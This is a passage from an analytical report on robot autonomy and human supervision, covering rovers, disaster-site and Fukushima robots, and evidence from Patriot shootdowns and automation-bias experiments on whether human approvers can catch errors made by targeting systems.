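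They then gave a conventional planning program 50 problems in each setting, with failures added at random. It found a safe plan for 350 of the 400 problems, including 49 of 50 in the lunar habitat and 43 of 50 for a team of robots on Mars. The worst result was 32 of 50, in a film-inspired scenario about a nuclear attack.

These problems existed only in software, so the researchers also ran 12 trials with real robots on Earth. A robot arm in a mock lunar habitat handled all seven of its trials safely. It abandoned its task when a person entered the work area, and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. NASA's humanoid robot Valkyrie, tested in a household scenario, succeeded in only three of five trials. The researchers attributed the failures to changes in lighting, which affected the colours the robot used to detect hazards. Whenever either robot detected a hazard, it responded appropriately.

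Seven successes are too few to show that the arm is safe near astronauts. A robot that failed a third of the time would still pass all seven independent trials about 6% of the time. The design also relies more heavily on learned software than JPL's path planner does. Its software detects hazards partly with a neural network, and a trained model chooses the response. More red teaming could add the danger of a spilled liquid to that model, but the model can't respond to a spill that the robot fails to detect.

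### Why the practice may not transfer to sites with people

Engineers let Perseverance drive itself partly because it would accomplish much less if it waited for orders. Stopping is also usually safe on Mars, where a parked rover can wait a day for help. If AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, makes a mistake, NASA may lose an expensive machine, but nobody is nearby to be hurt.

Engineers are also cautious about learned software because nobody can tow or repair the rover. Daftry and colleagues say learning methods are unpredictable and lack the mathematical guarantees that safe path planning needs. A written clearance check doesn't cover every danger, but engineers know which ones it covers and can test it separately from the software that proposes the path.

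This arrangement would suit some robots on Earth. In a nuclear store, a learned planner could propose routes while a simpler program enforced a minimum distance from the drums, much as the Safe-ROS monitor did with ordinary navigation software. Engineers could also keep new features switched off until they had tested them, and relax limits as evidence accumulated.

The check is much harder when people are nearby. Perseverance takes new pictures about once every metre, or every 24 seconds at top speed. Rocks don't move in that time, but a person could walk 30 m. A robot in a corridor would have to update its map many times a second and allow for where people might go next. It might also have to keep moving, because a robot that stops in a narrow exit during a fire could trap the people behind it.

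Rescue teams and soldiers also have less time to check plans. JPL can run a route through a simulation and have drivers compare it with pictures, but a team searching a collapsed building may have no map and only minutes to act.

The method would be even harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A program can measure whether a wheel will clear a rock, but a weapon's final check would have to recognise civilians and surrendering soldiers. Arkin's ethical governor has the same weakness.

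## Disaster sites: remote driving, supervision and autonomy compared

An operator outside a damaged building can usually steer a robot inside it in real time, which isn't possible with a robot on Mars. Operators still do this in almost every real emergency, although research robots have been exploring tunnels largely by themselves for years. Tests suggest that searches go best when the robots drive themselves and a person decides where they should look. There is much less evidence about tasks that involve handling objects, such as opening a valve.

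### What a disaster site does to a robot

Tracks and wheels slip on loose rubble, so a robot that counts their turns overestimates how far it has gone. Smoke and dust hide objects from cameras and also mislead lidar, because the laser light bounces off the particles and the software may record them as an obstacle. Thermal cameras work better in smoke because the heat radiation they detect has a wavelength longer than the width of most smoke particles, so it scatters less, but they can't see through water or ordinary window glass. Standing water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the map, and it hides any hole beneath it. Water also gets into electrical parts. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the owner, TEPCO (2026), traced a communications error in its newest robot arm to water that had seeped into a connector.

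Radiation leaves trapped electric charge in the insulating layers of computer chips and slowly darkens the glass in lenses. Motors usually last longer than electronics, although their grease and cable insulation also degrade. The damage depends mainly on the total dose, so a camera that tolerates a dose D lasts roughly

t = D / R

at a dose rate R. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026) gives about 15 to 70 grays an hour for the most radioactive part of an inspection route into the Unit 2 reactor. A camera that tolerates 1,000 grays would last between 14 and 67 hours there. A person would receive 5 grays, which is often fatal, in 4 to 20 minutes.

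Walls weaken radio signals, and the effect multiplies with each wall. If one reinforced wall lets through 1% of a signal's power, two let through 0.01%. Some robots trail a cable instead of using radio, and others drop small radio relays behind them.

### From the World Trade Center to robots that turn valves

After the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, search teams used small tracked robots to look into gaps that were too narrow or too hot for people and dogs. They sent robots into the rubble about eight times during the main search and lost one after its radio link failed. The cameras showed human remains but no survivors. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) describes these robots as mainly sources of information, not autonomous machines.

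The robots that entered Fukushima Daiichi from April 2011 did similar work, and several never came out. That October a robot called Quince lost its cable connection inside the Unit 2 building, and its operators had to leave it there. In February 2017 TEPCO pulled another robot out of Unit 2 after about two hours because its camera picture was darkening.

The accident prompted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to set up a competition based on work in a damaged plant. In the June 2015 final, 23 robots each had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. While the robots were indoors, DARPA interrupted the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time, so operators couldn't steer every movement. They generally chose the next action, and software calculated how the joints should move. Three robots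 finished all eight tasks. The winner, South Korea's DRC-Hubo, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, partly because it could kneel and roll on wheels while many rivals fell over.

### One operator and a team of robots

In DARPA's next competition, the Subterranean Challenge, teams used robots to search underground. The final took place in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky, where DARPA hid 40 objects, such as ropes, backpacks, phones and warm mannequins that stood in for survivors. Each team had an hour, one human operator and as many robots as that person could manage. A team scored a point for each report that named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 m of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

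*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Australian team CSIRO Data61 divided the work between the robots and their operator. The robots drove themselves and shared out the unexplored passages through a kind of auction, which gave each task to the best-placed robot with the right equipment. They exchanged maps whenever they were in radio range, so one robot could finish a tunnel that another had abandoned. If a robot had data that hadn't reached the base, it drove back until it had a connection. The operator could mark an area of the map as more or less important, send a robot to a particular point, or take over and steer. The team calls this directed autonomy and found it more effective than either steering the robots or leaving them alone.

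The operator also had to check what the robots had found. The team set its recognition software to flag anything that might be an object, because the software had never seen the course and would otherwise have missed too much. This produced many false alarms. Tracking software on the robots removed some, and the operator checked the remaining pictures before reporting anything.

CSIRO Data61 and CERBERUS, a team of European and American universities and companies, each found 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won the tie-break on speed. The third team found 18. The results were impressive for an hour in an unfamiliar mine, but the top two teams each missed 17 objects, and in a real search some of those could have been people.

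### Supervised and autonomous searches compared

Robinson and colleagues, several of whom worked on the CSIRO system, later tested how much the operator had contributed. They ran 12 half-hour searches over three days at a test site in Brisbane, each with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects. In half the runs, an operator could direct the robots. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator could only confirm or reject the objects they reported.

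The supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the autonomous teams, but their run-by-run lists add up to 79, apparently because the 81 includes two objects that came in after time ran out. The supervised teams also covered about 11% more ground. Operators steered by hand for about two minutes of each run and contributed mostly by setting priorities and choosing destinations.

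The supervised and autonomous teams scored equally in three of the six pairs of runs. Most of the gap in the overall totals came from one other pair, in which the supervised team found 14 objects and the autonomous team found 7. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the autonomous robots made little progress beyond it. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would have been enough to get a robot through. This suggests that a person is most valuable when a robot might get stuck, though the evidence is only one run.

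Operators were also slower to report objects when they were directing robots. On average, they took 1 minute 41 seconds to report an object after looking at its picture, compared with 31 seconds when they weren't directing robots. They also found directing the robots much more demanding. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators had distrusted the software, taken over and rolled the robots, damaging them. After watching the autonomous runs, both operators said they would intervene less. That would save effort, but it could also make them slower to notice a real mistake.

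The experiment was limited to two operators, each with about 100 runs of experience. They always did the supervised run before the autonomous one on the same course, so they already knew the layout when they checked the autonomous robots' pictures. The researchers had placed radio relays around the site in advance. In both kinds of run, someone also walked behind every robot, ready to press an emergency stop. No one could do that in a collapsed building, so the "fully autonomous" robots had more human protection than most would have at a real disaster site.

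The other four of the study's 16 missions were hour-long searches of natural caves in Queensland, with no autonomous runs for comparison. The teams found 16 of 44 objects there (36%), compared with 94% for supervised teams in Brisbane. The software may have improved between the two, but the caves were probably harder as well. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning* says the DARPA challenge showed across 16 missions that directed autonomy beats full autonomy. This overstates the evidence, because the comparison comes from six pairs of runs on an outdoor test course.

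### A robot opens a valve in a chemical plant

The equipment in a real emergency can be much more basic. In November 2024, two weeks after a fire in a German chemical plant, staff discovered a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. The plan was to make it harmless by letting in an inert gas, but someone had to open a valve beside the reactor. Turning the valve might set off any explosive residue inside, so the crisis managers cleared the area within about 200 m of the building and asked for robots. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) is an account by members of the task force that responded.

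The team chose a Telerob Telemax, a tracked ground robot with an arm, because larger robots wouldn't fit. It was compact enough for people to carry up the narrow stairwell. If they carried it up, they spent less time near the reactor but still had to enter the building.

The valve was 1.5 m above the floor and about a metre beyond the nearest place the robot could stand. The operators practised on a similar valve elsewhere and found they could reach it only by raising the robot on its flippers, which might tip it over. The plant's locksmiths made an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the end. A stiff gripper would have had to follow the valve lever's path exactly, but the rope could bend a little if the operator's aim was off. The team put yellow tape on the tip to make it visible in the dark, and fixed the tool firmly to the gripper because dropping it could have caused an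 explosion.

None of the driving or arm work was automated. The university team took off the robot's box of research equipment, which held lidar, thermal cameras and computers for mapping and exploring. The box wasn't sealed against acid and water, and it relied on Wi-Fi, which the team couldn't set up over that distance in time. They steered with the manufacturer's own radio and three cameras, using two relays on nearby roofs. A plant employee watched the video with them and pointed out the right reactor and valve.

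Driving a short distance through debris in poor light took about 10 minutes. The operators then hooked the loop over the lever and opened the valve. Firefighters had meant to fly a drone indoors for another view, but gave up because its radio signal didn't get through the building well enough. They used a second drone outside to watch a flow meter, which confirmed that the inert gas was going in. The corrosive surroundings damaged the robot's seals and tracks.

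Lichtenfeld and colleagues conclude that the mission probably prevented serious damage, and that better assistance would have made it faster and safer. They would have liked a robot that could drive to a point on a map, avoid collisions and warn of tipping. They also suggest cheap, disposable sensor boxes that could record a site even if nobody could transmit the data. They returned a year later to photograph the site, and are considering using pictures of burnt objects, such as tools and fire extinguishers, to test how well recognition software handles this kind of distribution shift. The mission is good evidence that remote driving can work at 200 m, but nobody tried an autonomous robot, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

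### Several operators and several robots

The drone pilots in Germany stood at a different spot from the ground robot's drivers. This is common in serious emergencies, where each machine usually has its own crew and controls, and the crews coordinate by talking. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared display would help.

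Eight pairs of volunteers, mostly students, worked in a computer model of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in Austria. One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, close it off with a valve, then find a dummy and bring it to safety. The drone couldn't lift anything and the ground robot couldn't measure radiation, so neither could finish alone. Each person controlled one robot throughout, and they shared the screen. Every pair tried all three arrangements.

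| Arrangement | Average time | Collisions | Correct answers about the situation | Workload score | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 293 s | 0.9 | 91% | 38 | 158 |
| Separate places, shared display | 352 s | 3.0 | 80% | 58 | 250 |
| Same room, separate displays | 385 s | 3.3 | 69% | 42 | 299 |

Sitting together and sharing a display seem to help in different ways. Pairs with separate displays knew less about what the other robot was doing and had to ask. Pairs in separate places found the work more tiring and trusted the system less, even though they saw the same pictures. People with more gaming or spatial skill had fewer collisions but weren't clearly faster.

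Kenan and colleagues didn't test people in separate places with separate displays, which is roughly how the crews worked in Germany. The differences were large for such a small study, but the volunteers weren't professional operators, and the simulation let them grasp an object with a single click. The robots also had no autonomy, so the study doesn't show whether a shared display would still matter if the robots mostly drove themselves. The results do suggest a rescue service could improve remote driving fairly cheaply by putting its operators in one room with the same screens.

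### Fuel debris at Fukushima

TEPCO has unusually strong reasons to use robots, and it has time to plan each movement. About 880 tonnes of melted fuel and other debris remain in three reactors, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams in two attempts, roughly a billionth of the total.

Both attempts used a telescopic device with a claw on the end, which workers had to position by hand, close to the reactor. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the first attempt stalled in 2024 after workers misordered the pipes used to push the device, and again when a camera stopped working. Before the second attempt, TEPCO fitted a new camera and trained workers to check the order of the pipes, according to The Independent. In April 2025, workers retrieved a piece of fuel debris weighing 0.187 grams. ANS's *TEPCO releases initial analysis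 of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025) gives its size as about 5 by 4 mm.

On October 2, 2026, TEPCO began putting a much larger arm into Unit 2. IRID, the Japanese institute that developed the arm, reports in *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) that it is 22 m long and weighs 4.6 tonnes, and that work on it began in 2017. The arm has 18 axes of movement and must pass through an opening with 10 to 20 mm to spare. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), operators in a remote control room start movement programs that engineers tested on full-size models of the opening. They use a mouse to move the arm along the programmed path while watching its camera feeds and a virtual model of the surroundings.

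People worked out the arm's movements beforehand, so this isn't quite remote driving. The method resembles a spacecraft running a stored plan, except that operators can watch the arm and stop it. Operators use ordinary remote driving for a smaller two-armed machine that changes the large arm's tools and cameras.

| Work at Fukushima | How people control it |
|---|---|
| Debris samples in 2024 and 2025 | Workers near the reactor adjusted the device by hand |
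| The 22 m arm in Unit 2 | Operators run pre-tested movements from a distance |
| The machine that changes the arm's tools | Remote driving |
| The crane that moves spent fuel in Unit 2 | Remote control |

TEPCO has also prepared for breakdowns. In July the brake on one of the arm's joints jammed, and engineers decided to replace the motor. The cameras were less resistant to radiation than the manufacturer had stated, so TEPCO switched to another type. The new cameras will also wear out before the job is done, and operators plan to replace them remotely. Tests showed that if every camera failed, operators could still bring the arm back using the program and the virtual model. If the arm gets stuck, they may have to cut part of it off.

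The current work should take about half a year, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Operators will first cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and scan the inside. They expect to start collecting debris, probably a few grams, in 2027.

TEPCO sent tiny drones into Unit 3 because the only usable opening was about 140 mm wide (TEPCO, *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones*, 2026). The drones made 21 flights in March 2026, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). Their pictures showed a hole up to 3 m across in the bottom of the reactor vessel, and TEPCO hopes to remove debris through it. The company doesn't expect to begin large-scale removal from Unit 3 before fiscal 2037.

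Spent fuel is easier to move because it is still in regular assemblies under water. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) reports that radiation beside the Unit 2 pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour. A worker there would reach Japan's annual limit of 50 millisieverts in 10 to 17 hours. Operators therefore control the crane remotely, and by mid-August they had removed 7 of the 587 spent assemblies, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026).

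Using a robot doesn't always reduce workers' radiation exposure. In September 2025, a remotely driven robot surveyed a room in Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi and measured less radiation than in 2016. TEPCO then decided to have workers carry in the next instrument, because setting it up and removing it with a robot would have exposed them to more radiation than doing it by hand (*TEPCO's 福島第一原子力発電所 3号機パーソナルエアロック室の調査状況 (2025)*).

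Greater autonomy at Fukushima is still at the planning stage. The government and TEPCO intend to launch a group of companies and universities to work on it (Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*). The group might develop drones that inspect buildings and arms that cut and remove pipes (Kim, 2026, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*).

### Why people still do the driving

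In Germany, the team's assistance software needed a better radio link than plain remote driving did, so it was the first thing they had to give up when the signal was weak. Weak signals therefore reduced autonomy there, although they are commonly used to argue for it. A robot with its software and sensors sealed inside could have avoided this problem, but researchers often leave their equipment open so that they can change it quickly.

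Disasters are also rare and unlike each other. CSIRO Data61 had three years of competition to improve its robots and knew which objects to look for. A fire service may use its robot only a few times a year, on unmapped sites, and has little reason to pay for software it can't test beforehand. At nuclear sites, regulators also demand evidence that the software is safe. Some of the technology has reached the market anyway, mainly for mapping mines, where customers use it often enough to justify the cost.

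Remote driving has its own problems, so the case for it may weaken as autonomous robots get cheaper and tougher. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research finding that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. Each remotely driven robot also needs at least one trained operator, which limits how much of a large site a team can search.

No organisation appears to be campaigning to ban autonomous rescue robots. *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control* (2025) calls robot teams that need no human intervention the field's long-term objective. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) expects a more modest change, in which partly autonomous robots work alongside emergency crews. Robinson and colleagues recommend keeping an operator "for now" because supervised teams found more. Lichtenfeld and colleagues warn that unreliable research software could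 harm the robot, the site or bystanders, which is a reason for better testing rather than a ban.

A narrower restriction might still make sense, with rescue services letting robots explore freely but requiring human approval before they move anything that might collapse, leak or explode. A wrong turn while exploring usually just loses time, but opening the wrong valve or shifting a beam above a trapped person could kill someone. At the German plant, this rule would have changed almost nothing, since the operators already had an employee confirm the valve. It would be more harmful deep inside a building with no signal, where a robot that had found someone suffocating under a light panel would have to leave them there while it drove back to get approval.

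## Whether a human supervisor can catch the machine's errors

A rule that requires human approval protects people only if the approver can recognise a bad action and refuse it. Most positions on armed robots rely on such a person. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the draft treaty text for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but neither phrase specifies what the person must be able to do.

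To catch an error, a supervisor needs enough time to notice it and act. They also need information that doesn't come from the machine, because someone who sees only the machine's label for a target has nothing to check it against. They have to know the machine's weak points, such as which civilian vehicles it confuses with tanks. They need the authority to refuse, and a superior who won't punish them for slowing things down. They also need a way to stop the machine, which they lose if the radio link fails.

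### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an accurate machine will send its supervisor mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. In an invented example, a drone's recognition software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military targets. It flags 19 of the targets (95%) and 49 of the other 980 objects (5%). It has classified 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, which makes it 95% accurate, but only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are right.

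Now suppose that a supervisor reviews every flag, approves all 19 real targets and rejects a share r of the false ones. The share of approved attacks that are wrong is

49(1 − r) / (19 + 49(1 − r)).

A supervisor who rejects 80% of the targets the machine flags by mistake still approves about 10 of them, so about a third of the approved attacks are wrong. If haste lowers the rejection rate, that share becomes much larger.

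| False flags the supervisor rejects | Wrong attacks approved | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 2 | 11% |
| 80% | about 10 | 34% |
| 50% | about 25 | 56% |
| 20% | about 39 | 67% |
| None | 49 | 72% |

The supervisor would have to reject 98% of the false flags to cut the share of wrong attacks to 5%. Even 80% may be optimistic, because the objects that fool the software are often those that look most like targets, and they may also fool a person looking at the same picture.

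The result depends on where the army sends the drone. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, as might happen near an armoured column, only about 1% of the approved attacks would be mistakes with the same recogniser and supervisor.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human supervision did not stop American Patriot air defence units from shooting down two friendly aircraft and killing three people during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot units also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to classify objects in the sky. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each attack.

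The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights in those 30 days at about 41,000, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Patriots mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one flight in 20,000, but those two mistakes made up 18% of their 11 engagements.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display identified it as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria covered many types of these missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, so it didn't answer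 the battery's radio query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire. A launcher fired an interceptor at the nonexistent missile, and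 the interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 instead. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, considered the board's judgment hindsight.

The crews' trust in the software is a standard example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. But the Army had encouraged that trust. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify objects, and Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that this information never reached operator training. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person still confirmed the mistaken attack, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

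People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a machine that is right. The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, but trains its crews to rely more on their own judgment. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Supervisors therefore need to know when the machine is likely to be right, and telling them to distrust it is not enough.

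### Experiments on targeting advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine in a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

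In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72% initially to 54% in those cases. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answer in 67% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people deferred almost as often to a machine that answered only in a text box.

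These numbers are striking, but participants had only a shaky memory to check the robot's advice against, because the picture held no clue to the answer when it was shown again. Changing an answer is reasonable if the robot seems better at the task, and in the second experiment participants on average thought it was. None of the participants was recruited as a military operator, and the researchers did not model the task on real targeting.

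*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

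The main analysis covered easier rounds, in which people could compare the aircraft with a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to and experience of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was unfinished, while the public barely distinguished between the two. But both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed.

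The results suggest that training helps but don't prove it, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. A short online exercise leaves out fatigue, fear and the habits that form over months of watching a machine get things right. Even a low error rate may be too high. If the supervisor in the invented example accepted 8.3% of the false flags, about 18% of the approved attacks would still be wrong.

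The difference between the two studies suggests that independent evidence matters a lot, although the studies differ in too many other ways to compare their percentages directly. Motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine findings of automation bias and four studies that found none, and reports much weaker evidence of bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the machine's advice. But Patriot crews were doing their own job with lives at stake, so motivation and expertise don't remove the problem when time is short and the software is the main source of information.

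### Supervising a robot that moves

Movement errors are usually easier to see than targeting errors, because a stuck robot stops making progress. But supervisors also have to know when to leave a robot alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The simulation used software from the CSIRO team that competed in DARPA's underground challenge. Eleven participants were novices, 11 had some experience with AI or robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once, by giving the robot a new waypoint. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next.

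Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing after allowing for differences between the tunnels. The robot explored more ground with help from experienced or intermediate operators than alone, but novices' help made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident as the experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10 respectively.

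In one tunnel the robot did better without help. Its only serious mistake came late in the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter new one, and few people noticed. This resembles the kind of error that matters most with weapons, in which the machine runs smoothly while doing the wrong thing.

These results are tentative because there were only five experienced operators. Each person completed four of the 108 runs, but the analysis seems to treat the runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

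A supervisor doesn't have to prevent every error if someone can correct it afterwards. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, discuss robots that sort radioactive waste inside sealed boxes. As an illustration, they suppose that a robot fails at 5% of its tasks and that attempts to recover fail 5% of the time. The final failure rate is then

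0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

This holds only if recovery is equally likely to fail after every error. A clouded window could make the robot drop an object and also keep the operator from seeing the drop, and the real rate would then be higher. The possibility of recovery is still a good reason to accept more autonomy in sorting waste than in firing weapons, where a mistake usually cannot be undone.

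### How many machines one person can watch

Robotics researchers often estimate how many robots one operator can serve with the formula

N = 1 + A/H,

where A is how long each robot can work alone and H is how long the operator takes to help it. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute's help, one person can serve up to ten. This assumes that the robots need help in turn. If two get stuck at once, one has to wait, which is usually harmless for a robot mapping a mine.

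The limit is tighter when the supervisor has to spot an error before it causes harm. Suppose someone checks n screens in rotation, spends s seconds on each, and needs d seconds to decide and stop the machine. If the first sign of trouble appears just after they look away, they will catch it in time only if

ns + d ≤ w,

where w is the time between that sign and the harm. With the Tornado crew's one minute, and invented values of 5 seconds per screen and 30 seconds to decide, one person could watch six machines. With only 30 seconds' warning, they couldn't reliably supervise even one.

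Those figures also apply only if the person always pays attention. The general who asked for an investigation of the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Alarms could reduce the need to watch, and most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study wanted the robot to ask for help. But a recogniser that confidently labels a bus as a troop carrier would not raise an alarm. Making the alarms more sensitive would produce more false ones, and Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that people may then start to ignore them.

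Armies want each person to handle more. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed 20 people to match a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. This leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Whether approval is only nominal

Critics of supervised weapons argue that approval under pressure soon becomes a formality. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares this to operating a radiotherapy machine that often halted with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses. Hawley similarly complains that officials treated the requirement for human control of Patriot as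 met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

An army buys targeting software to save time, and a supervisor who properly investigates every suggestion uses up much of the time saved. This is another reason to expect supervisors to miss errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental work also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgment.

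The main fault may sometimes lie in the policy a supervisor follows rather than in a quick approval. Some early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets proposed by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, even a careful officer who followed the policy would have approved some wrong targets.

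Supporters of supervision reply that armies can restore real control through training, better displays and narrower missions. The West Point study offers some support for training, and after 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the software's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they hadn't practised. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying weapons before the military awards a contract, partly to show where they are likely to fail. Supervisors would still need to learn about those weaknesses in training.

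The evidence for better displays is mixed. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants reached their own judgment before seeing the robot's, as is commonly suggested, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot's differed. Showing the supervisor a second sensor's picture, or the known positions of friendly aircraft, would probably help more because it gives them a reason to disagree with the machine.

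Narrower missions look most promising because they reduce the number of errors that reach the supervisor. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. In the invented example, if tighter criteria cut the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% without missing more targets, the recogniser would produce about 5 false flags instead of 49. If the supervisor rejected 80% of them, about 5% of the approved attacks would be wrong. Rarer errors might also make the supervisor less alert, as earlier research on consistently accurate automation suggests. But even if the rejection rate fell to 20%, about 17% of approved attacks would be wrong, half the share with the broad criteria and a careful supervisor.

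### Where supervision works

The evidence supports relying on supervisors when they have time, can check the facts for themselves and can correct a mistake. JPL's rover drivers and the operators at the German chemical plant, for example, had time to check before the robot acted. Experienced people add most in this kind of work.

Human approval can also work for a single strike if the operator has a clear picture of the situation and the weapon won't fire without approval. An operator who freezes under pressure then prevents the attack, whereas the same operator would allow it if the weapon fired unless ordered to stop.

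Missile defence is different because failing to fire can also kill people, and even Hawley accepts that a large attack may require nearly autonomous operation. A supervisor can't be expected to catch individual errors during such an attack, but can decide when to switch on the automatic mode. Other officers can keep friendly aircraft on safe routes, and engineers can narrow the criteria for identifying a target.

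Human supervision is least convincing as a safeguard for weapons that search for people or vehicles among civilians. Real targets may be rare, the images ambiguous and the time short, and one person may be watching several machines. Critics are probably right that supervisors in those conditions would often approve targets without properly checking them. Nobody appears to have published data on how often military crews reject false targets in combat, and without it an army can't show that its supervisors make such weapons safe enough.

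## Whether robots save lives and who answers for the harm

A weapon whose supervisor misses some of its errors might still be worth using if it saved more lives than it took. Whether it does depends on whose lives one counts. A robot can spare the soldier it replaces and still kill more enemy soldiers, endanger nearby civilians or make the next war easier to start. UN monitors count civilian casualties carefully, but armies are selective about what they publish, and nobody can count deaths in future wars.

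### The robot's own side

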